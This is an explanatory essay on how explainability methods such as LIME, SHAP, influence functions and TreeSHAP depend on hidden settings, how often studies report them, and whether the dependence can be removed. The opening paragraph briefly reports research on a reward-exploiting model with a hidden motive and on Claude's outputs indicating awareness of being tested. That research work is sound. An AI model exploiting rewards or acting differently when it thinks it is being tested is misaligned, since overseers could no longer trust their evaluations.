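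Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an AI agent used the tool to look for the hidden motive of the reward-exploiting model. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using other tools.

Some summary figures depend on how many texts the researchers read. Anthropic reports that on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, the texts indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. The researchers read 50 texts per problem and counted the problem if any of them indicated this awareness. If each text independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of indicating it, reading 50 texts would give a figure of 26 per cent, while reading ten would give about 6 per cent. The comparison with ordinary use, where the figure was below 1 per cent, is more informative than the 26 per cent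 itself.

### Tracing outputs to training data

Another group of explainers traces an output to the examples a model learned from. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to do for every example. Influence functions instead use a local approximation of the training loss around the finished model:

$$\tau(z',z_i)=-\nabla f(z')^{\top}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_i).$$

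Here $z_i$ is a training example with loss $L(z_i)$, and $f(z')$ is the output to explain. The gradients measure how the loss and the output change with the model's parameters. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The regularisation setting $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable when the loss is almost flat in some directions.

This setting can change which example looks most influential. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in another. The gradients of example A overlap with those of the output only in the first direction, with a product of 1 (ignoring signs). Those of example B overlap only in the second, with a product of 0.001. Each score is the product divided by the curvature plus $\lambda$:

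| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested such settings on image and text models in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. They measured accuracy with a standard metric, the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data and add up the attributions of the examples in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score for one version of influence functions.

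The best settings differed between datasets. Taking the gradients after five rounds of training worked best for a model of handwritten digits but poorly for a model of photographs. The best choice for one setting also depended on the others. An earlier study had found, surprisingly, that keeping more detail from the gradients made a method called TRAK less accurate. Wang and colleagues show that $\lambda$ was too small in that study, and that more detail helps when $\lambda$ is larger.

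Unlike most explanations of features, these attributions have a clear standard of correctness, because researchers can retrain models to measure what the data contributed. But tuning the settings this way can take hundreds of retrained models, and influence functions are meant to avoid retraining. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without it, which worked well for several methods and datasets in their tests.

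## How often these choices are studied and reported

Wang and colleagues' tests of influence functions belong to a literature that examines explainers themselves. A much larger literature only uses explainers, for instance to show which measurements drive a model's forecast of sepsis deaths. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reports that the papers introducing LIME and SHAP each had more than 12,500 citations by May 2023. The complaint that explainers' inner workings are little studied still applies to much of this larger literature, though no longer to the work that examines explainers directly.

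### Tools first, theory later

SHAP's tree explainer computes interventional attributions with Interventional TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020 without a proof that it returns the correct Shapley values. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, gave what they call the first complete proof, partly so that people would not have to treat TreeSHAP as "a black box to explain a black box".

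The algorithm gets the exact answer without going through every coalition. It can do so for the following reasons.

1. A tree is a sum of its leaves, so by the linearity axiom one can work out the attributions for each leaf separately and add them up.
2. Take the explained row, one background row and the conditions on the path to one leaf. If both rows meet the conditions on a feature, that feature makes no difference. Laberge and Pequignot prove that leaving out such features doesn't change the Shapley values of the others. If neither row meets the conditions on some feature, no mixture of the two rows reaches the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.
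3. That leaves $a$ features on which only the explained row meets the conditions and $b$ features on which only the background row does. A mixture reaches the leaf only if it takes the first group from the explained row and the second from the background row.

If the leaf's output is $v$, each feature in the first group receives the first of these amounts, and each feature in the second group receives the second:

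$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,v,\qquad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,v .$$

Laberge and Pequignot's example is a model that outputs 1 if two features are both positive and 0 otherwise. For the row $(1,1)$ and the background row $(-1,-1)$, $a=2$ and $b=0$, so each feature receives one half.

The algorithm turned out to be correct, so the missing proof had not led anyone to wrong attributions. The proof also leaves open which rows belong in the background and whether a user should want interventional attributions at all. Other explainers have a similar history:

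| Explainer | Published | What came later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2016 | First theoretical analysis (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) | 4 years |
| SHAP | 2017 | Causal argument for how KernelSHAP fills in missing features (Janzing and colleagues, 2019) | 2 years |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | New uniqueness proofs, after others had found counterexamples to the original claims (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) | 6 years |
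| Interventional TreeSHAP | 2020 | First complete proof (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) | 2 years |

### Fifty runs on the same row

Experiments also lagged behind. As late as 2021, *To trust or not to trust an explanation* described some rather basic behaviours of LIME and SHAP as "not previously reported". Amparore and colleagues wrote a Python program called LEAF that scores explanations, and used it on four datasets and six types of model. For each combination, they explained each of 100 rows 50 times and calculated the average Jaccard index between the features that different runs selected.

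Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME and that its advantage is limited to data with few features. On a dataset about drug use, SHAP selected the same features in every run. That dataset has only ten features, which form 1,024 coalitions (subsets of features), and the researchers allowed SHAP to evaluate up to 5,000. The other datasets had 15, 30 and 279 features, too many for SHAP to evaluate every coalition, and its selections varied between runs. Neural networks and support vector machines were the hardest models to explain consistently.

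Amparore and colleagues also point out that SHAP's guarantee of matching the model's output holds only if the user sees every attribution. For one person in the drug data, the model's output was 0.72, but an explanation showing only the top four features added up to 0.67. LIME, which gives no such guarantee, was off by about 0.22 on average for the same person. But on LIME's own perturbations, its line fitted the model much better than SHAP's (0.76 against 0.38, where 1 is perfect). They note that this test favours LIME, because LIME fits its line to perturbations of that kind.

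Another of their tests uses the explanation as advice on how to change the prediction. For a 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81, LEAF used SHAP's explanation to find changes to three features that should lower the risk to 0.5, including reducing her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. With all three changes, the model's output was about 0.49. The researchers picked this case because it worked well. In the drug data, such advice was unreliable for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models, whichever explainer it came from.

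Some of this was less new than Amparore and colleagues suggest. Zhang and colleagues had studied LIME's varying selections in 2019, as they acknowledge, and Visani and colleagues had proposed stability indices for LIME in 2020. The findings about SHAP seem more original. The Jaccard index ignores the order of the selected features, so the rankings may have varied even where the score was perfect.

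Since then, research on explainers has grown quickly, and dozens of LIME variants existed by the time of Knab and colleagues' survey. Critics also respond to new tools sooner. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and three other groups published tests or criticisms of them that year.

### What data scientists do when explainers disagree

People who use several explainers see the effects of hidden choices when the explainers disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen explainers disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different explainers were not comparable, so they compared the top features,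 their order and their signs instead. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups, so the share of all data scientists who notice such conflicts is probably lower.

To measure the disagreement, they ran LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news texts and photographs. They either raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. For example, they used 400 steps for integrated gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. The remaining explanation is that the methods target different quantities.

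In most comparisons on the news texts, two explainers agreed on less than 10 per cent of the positions in their rankings of the top 11 words. The texts averaged about 44 words, so two random rankings would agree on about 2 per cent. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, perhaps because both worked with the same ready-made segments. For individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

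Some of the scores for tabular data are harder to interpret. One measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and the researchers treat anything below 75 per cent as a real disagreement. On COMPAS, the dataset about defendants, they compared the top five of only seven features. Two random top fives would share 71 per cent on average, so a score of 71 per cent would not indicate agreement. Another measure counts only features in exactly the same position. If one explainer ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them E, A, B, C, D, the score is zero, even though A, B, C and D are in the same order in both rankings.

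In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS model and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time when it was an option, but chose an explainer that multiplies the gradient by the input only 7 per cent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. A further 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data.

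Choosing by intuition is risky because a correct explanation of a faulty model ought to look wrong. One participant took the surprisingly large attributions for age and race as a possible sign of biased data. Another considered what the explainer measures and saw no reason to think the gradient holds "anywhere other than very locally".

Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who said they had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 (86 per cent) resolved them by ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them. Those 12 were about half of all participants. Some of the others used a measure of fidelity to decide. But *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many such measures too, so users also have to choose among them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explainers a goal of the model's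 training, which changes the model and leaves the explainers' settings as they were.

### Papers that use explainers

Mainali and Weber looked at 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, explained it after training and called it explainable or interpretable. Only 35 of the papers (19 per cent) evaluated their explanations in any way, such as with a case study or a test of fidelity.

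| Explainer used in the paper | Evaluated | Not evaluated | Share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method | 16 | 33 | 33% |
| SHAP | 10 | 92 | 10% |
| LIME | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Several methods | 6 | 13 | 32% |

Nearly half of the papers with an evaluation proposed a new method, which gave the researchers a particular reason to test it. Of the papers that simply used SHAP, one in ten tested the result. The review covers only open-access papers that mention LIME or SHAP, and one person read them all, but the shares are so low that a few misjudged papers would hardly matter.

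SHAP's popularity makes this more important. In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 articles from highly ranked journals and found SHAP in 35 of them and LIME in 10. The review focuses on biomedical uses, but the articles come from many fields, including ten from civil engineering and eight from healthcare. The reviewers warn that the choice of background data can "materially affect attributions". In 19 of the 35 articles, the model was XGBoost, which SHAP can explain without background data, so a reader also needs to know whether the researchers supplied any.

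Explainers are less common in some parts of medicine. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies, seven of which used SHAP. In sepsis research, by contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* found 64 studies with such methods. SHAP was again the most common, and most of the studies used their methods to rank features for the whole model.

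These reviews count which explainers researchers used or whether they evaluated them. No review appears to count how many papers state the background data, kernel width, number of samples or random seed, though one may exist for a particular field. The closest is *CLE-SH* (2024), which examined how recent medical papers present SHAP results. It reports that 81.8 per cent had no dependence plot, a chart of how a feature's attribution changes with its value. Many papers showed only some of their features in SHAP's summary chart, and only 15 per cent of those papers had used a feature selection method. The cut-off is a choice that affects what readers see, and in most of these papers it had no statistical basis.

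If a paper doesn't state its settings, a reader might still find them in the code. That usually isn't possible in cancer research, judging by *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* (Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, 2025). It covers 45 studies, the 15 most recent on each of diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. Of these, 82 per cent reported the most important features and how they relate to the outcome, but 93 per cent gave no details about access to the code. If both figures refer to all 45, at least 34 studies reported the important features without saying how to access the code. Code was available somewhat more often in *Artificial intelligence methods applied to longitudinal data from electronic health records*, a review of models that predict cancer, where 36 per cent of studies had code online.

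Some papers state their settings. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) cites three that used a different number of background rows from the 100 that SHAP's documentation suggested. The study found that, for small neural networks, both individual attributions and overall rankings fluctuated when the background was a small random sample. The number of rows is therefore worth reporting, but readers can't tell from it which rows were used. A random seed doesn't always make a run repeatable either, as Hwang and colleagues found with KernelSHAP's coalitions. Readers who want to assume SHAP's defaults also need to know which version was used.

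### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use checklists to get authors to report what readers need to judge or repeat a study. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* (El Emam, Leung and colleagues, 2024) combines several earlier checklists into one with 37 items. The publisher JMIR recommends it but does not require it.

Three of the items concern explanations. They cover the most important features and their relation to the outcome, the plausibility of the model's outputs, and how an end user would interpret the results. None covers the method for calculating importance. The example for the first item is a paper that presents SHAP values and compares them with earlier research. That comparison is useful, but two background datasets could produce different rankings that both look plausible to a doctor.

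The checklist is much stricter about the model. Authors who follow it should report how they tuned the hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure) and the final values. They should also report data transformations, which would include how they grouped ages into bins. Another item covers how they handled missing data, but this means gaps in the patients' records, not the features that SHAP treats as missing.

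TRIPOD+AI, a checklist with 27 main items for studies of prediction models in healthcare, has the same gap. The items that Smiley and colleagues list cover the type of model, the tuning of its hyperparameters and the availability of the code, but not an explainer's settings. Available code would often reveal those settings, but 93 per cent of the cancer studies failed to meet the item on code.

El Emam and colleagues expect their checklist to reduce the number of papers that leave out a model's hyperparameters. Neither checklist includes the kernel width or the background data, so papers report these only if their authors think to include them or a reviewer asks.

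## Whether the dependence can be removed

If every paper reported its explainer's settings, readers would know which choices produced an explanation, but other choices could still give a different explanation of the same output. The problem would disappear if one set of choices were right for every purpose, but several theorems rule this out for complicated models.

### Eight explainers and their neighbourhoods

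Han and colleagues worked out the neighbourhood and error measure behind each of the eight explainers they studied. The last column of the table applies their results to the model $f(x)=3x$ at $x=2$, with zero as the value of a missing feature.

| Explainer | Inputs it considers | What the surrogate has to match | Result for $3x$ at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | input plus random noise | outputs | 3 |
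| SmoothGrad | input plus random noise | gradients | 3 |
| Plain gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | gradients | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | gradients | 6 |
| Gradient × input | input scaled by a factor close to 1 | gradients | 6 |
| LIME | some features set to zero, LIME's weights | outputs | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | some features set to zero, Shapley weights | outputs | 6 |
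| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | change in output | 6 |

(This LIME is simpler than the Python package's version for tables, which draws new values from bins.)

Their "no free lunch" theorem says that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the surrogate. Let $G$ be the set of allowed surrogates and $\ell$ the error at one input. The distance between the model and the surrogates is the worst error of the best surrogate:

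$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x).$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$. Han and colleagues prove this by finding the input where the explanation's error is largest. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from the explained input to the input with the largest error.

The best straight-line approximation to $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 is $x-\tfrac18$, which is never off by more than $\tfrac18$. Every other line is off by more than that somewhere. The line $2x-1$ matches the curve almost perfectly near $x=1$ but is off by 1 at $x=0$. The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one bad point, which may lie in a region the user doesn't care about. It therefore doesn't rule out a best explanation once somebody has fixed the neighbourhood.

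Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for choosing between explainers, which is that if the model is of the same kind as the surrogate, the explainer should be able to return the model itself. For $3x$ this means returning 3, so when features are continuous they recommend the three explainers that add noise. The other five return the slope times the value, which is 6 at $x = 2$. It would be harsh to call this a mistake, since 6 is the feature's contribution relative to zero, and Han and colleagues show that a small change to the error measure would make integrated gradients return the slope.

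A more serious failure occurs with $\sin(x)$ at $x=\pi$. The function equals 0 at both $\pi$ and zero, so an explainer that only switches the feature between those two values gives it no credit, although the slope at $x=\pi$ is −1.

For yes/no features, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion meet the requirement. None of the eight methods suits a feature that takes several separate values, such as the number of children.

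The requirement rules out some explainers but doesn't determine the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad meets it at every noise level, yet its slope for the rippled line ranged from 6 to 1. Experiments can't determine the neighbourhood either. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the features each explainer ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, the five explainers that scale features or set them to zero did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

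### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The user starts with a set $\mathcal F$ of models that seem possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for the row $x_0$ narrows this set, and the explanation $\mathcal E$ may narrow it further:

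$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

They call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model that the prediction left possible. This is a very weak requirement. For example, a decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero at the explained row rules out only trees that split exactly there.

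Their main test is therefore stricter. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it rules out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other rows. Many common explanations fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the user also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
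| Interventional SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor, a rule under which most rows get the same label | a tree of any depth | the depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual, an input that gets the other label | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or no closer input gets the other label |

A simple curve illustrates the result for gradients. Suppose a model's output is 1 at $x=1$, and the user knows only that its slope stays between −5 and 5. The output at 1.1 must then lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Learning that the slope at $x=1$ is 2 hardly helps, because the slope could change immediately afterwards. But if the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of $x$, the output at 1.1 must lie between 1.19 and 1.21.

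SHAP's attributions depend on the average output and on the outputs for rows that share at least one exact value with the explained row. If all features are continuous, a random row almost never shares a value with it. A deep enough tree can therefore give any outputs on a sample of other rows without changing the attributions. The proof doesn't directly apply to tables with many yes/no columns, where rows often share values.

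A depth limit is more useful when it is small, because the proof for trees of depth $K$ uses samples of about $2^K$ rows, which is 8 rows for depth 3 but about a million for depth 20. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually search for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, so in practice they don't provide the guarantee in the table.

These results assume exact calculations, so more perturbations or background rows can't overturn them. Explaining any finite number of rows doesn't help either. But the test requires certainty, and by that standard even a million known outputs of an arbitrary differentiable function place no limits on its output for the next row. Someone who assumes that a trained model is fairly smooth can learn more. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future work and accept that explanations can be useful for debugging.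 They also stress that an informative explanation may still be of little use, since an explanation can pass the test by ruling out only a few patterns of outputs.

### Starting from the question

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, these methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

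Two functions of a single feature show how this can happen. Both $x^2$ and $3x-2x^2$ equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution at $x=1$ to equal the rise in output, which is 1 for both. A small increase in $x$ from there raises the first output but lowers the second, so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell which way to move the feature to raise the output. Integrated gradients and SHAP treat each term of a sum separately, so the same problem can affect any feature of a larger model.

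For this question, the plain gradient gives the correct slopes, 2 and −1. This is a good reason to state the question first and derive the settings from it. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the task is clear, one can often query the model repeatedly instead of using an attribution method.

Some questions can be answered with only a few queries. Suppose a refused applicant wants to know how much less debt would have led to approval. If reducing debt never hurts an applicant, ten queries are enough to find a threshold that lies between $0 and $10,000 to within $10.

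Stating the question clearly can also resolve a dispute about whether an attribution is wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods, including SHAP and LIME, for crediting suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus background noise and another measures only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second sensor deserves credit if we are asking what the model uses, but not if we are asking which readings are associated with the signal.

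People often ask only "why?", which doesn't specify a kernel width or a comparison group. An analyst who fills in these details is again making a choice for the reader. For instance, choosing between interventional and conditional attributions is easy only after somebody has decided whether the explanation is about the model or the data. A developer, a doctor and a patient may also need different explanations of the same output.

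### Reporting a range

An analyst who doesn't know the reader's question can run the explainer with several reasonable settings and report all the results, as Hwang and colleagues recommend for repeated runs. For $x^2$ at $x=1$, the slope was 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 and 2 over the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. Both slopes are positive, but the size is uncertain. In the two-feature LIME example, the coefficient went from +0.64 with a narrow kernel to −0.50 with a very wide one, so reporting both would show the reader that even the sign depends on the neighbourhood.

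Averaging such results is misleading. The mean of +0.64 and −0.50 is 0.07, which suggests that the feature hardly matters, although it has a clear effect in both neighbourhoods. Averaging over random seeds does not have this problem, because those runs all estimate the same quantity.

Reporting explanations for a range of settings multiplies the computing time, and somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable. An analyst who tries only wide kernels will find that the explanations agree, which is reassuring but reflects the narrow choice of settings. A model's builder can also exploit the way an explainer samples data to make an audit look clean, so even a full list of settings doesn't guarantee a trustworthy explanation.

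### Repairing the explainer

A third possibility is to design an explainer without the fault. Amoukou and Brunel did this for models that follow different rules in different regions, where SHAP and LIME give credit to features from a rule that didn't produce the output. Their method, R-LOCO, explains regions instead of single rows:

1. For each feature, it trains a model without that feature and records how much worse the prediction for each row becomes.
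2. It groups rows for which the same features matter to a similar degree.
3. It gives every row in a group the group's average importance for each feature.

If a group lies entirely within one region, the other regions' rules don't affect its attributions. Any rows placed in the wrong group bias the attributions in proportion to their share.

Amoukou and Brunel tested this on artificial models with independent features, where they knew which features each rule used. They left out the features that select the rule and counted how many of the features in use each method ranked at the top:

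| Model | R-LOCO | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear rules | 97% | 41% | 53% |
| Two curved rules | 86% | 30% | 43% |
| Rules with interactions | 67% | 44% | 44% |

For the linear rules, choosing two of the five remaining features at random would give 40 per cent, so SHAP did barely better than chance.

But this test suits R-LOCO because it counts every feature in the active rule, no matter how little the feature contributed to the row's output. If the active rule adds two features with values of 0.01 and 0.9, nearly all of the output of 0.91 comes from the second, but R-LOCO with one group per rule gives both the same importance. R-LOCO also doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, which a refused applicant would want to know.

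R-LOCO has settings of its own, including the grouping algorithm and the measure of error. Its score on the model with interactions fell from 67 to 50 per cent with a tree-based grouping algorithm. The measure of error can matter even more. If a model returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative, squared errors are identical under both rules, so R-LOCO can't separate the regions unless it also records the direction of the errors. The method removes one source of misleading credit, but the user now has to choose how to form the groups.

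### Models that need no explainer

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for giving up post-hoc explanations when decisions seriously affect people's lives. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. This argument applies best to surrogate models, which imitate the original model. An exact Shapley value doesn't imitate the model and can correctly summarize its outputs. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries or trends instead of explanations.

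Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant can see which rule applied without perturbations or background data. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret, so this comparison alone doesn't show that simple models can match complex ones. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

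Simple models involve choices too. CORELS, the algorithm that produced these rules, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Changing $\lambda$ changes the model itself, so it can't produce two conflicting explanations of the same model.

Some choice of importance measure remains, though. Anyone can read the coefficients of a linear credit score, but a lender still needs a comparison group to say which feature counted most against an applicant. The commentary on Regulation B allows two groups for this purpose.

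Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies profit from secrecy. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

Researchers disagree about how often such alternatives exist. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the researchers gained more by using interpretable models to find errors in the data. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, reply that many companies lack the expertise to build accurate interpretable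 models, so they have to choose between basic ones, which perform worse, and ready-made opaque models.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether interpretable models can match opaque ones on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as still competitive with neural networks, especially on small datasets, but notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that large pretrained tabular models often beat boosted trees. These pretrained models are opaque, although *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tries to build interpretable versions. An interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched every opaque model it was compared with on one dataset but was less accurate than some of them on another. A lender would therefore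 have to test the alternatives on its own data.

For text, simple rules are not a realistic substitute, and a model designed to be interpretable may be only partly interpretable. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each of its intermediate results. Those results come from an opaque part of the network that can mix information from several words, so the weights don't reliably show which words mattered.

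Researchers have since made progress on language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys designs that build interpretability into the architecture, for example by dividing a model into separate modules or tying its internal representations to human concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained Steerling-8B to attribute its output to input tokens, understandable concepts and training data. The model is competitive with open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, and in their experiments, interpretability improved as models grew. They compared it with open models of its own class, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for the most capable systems.
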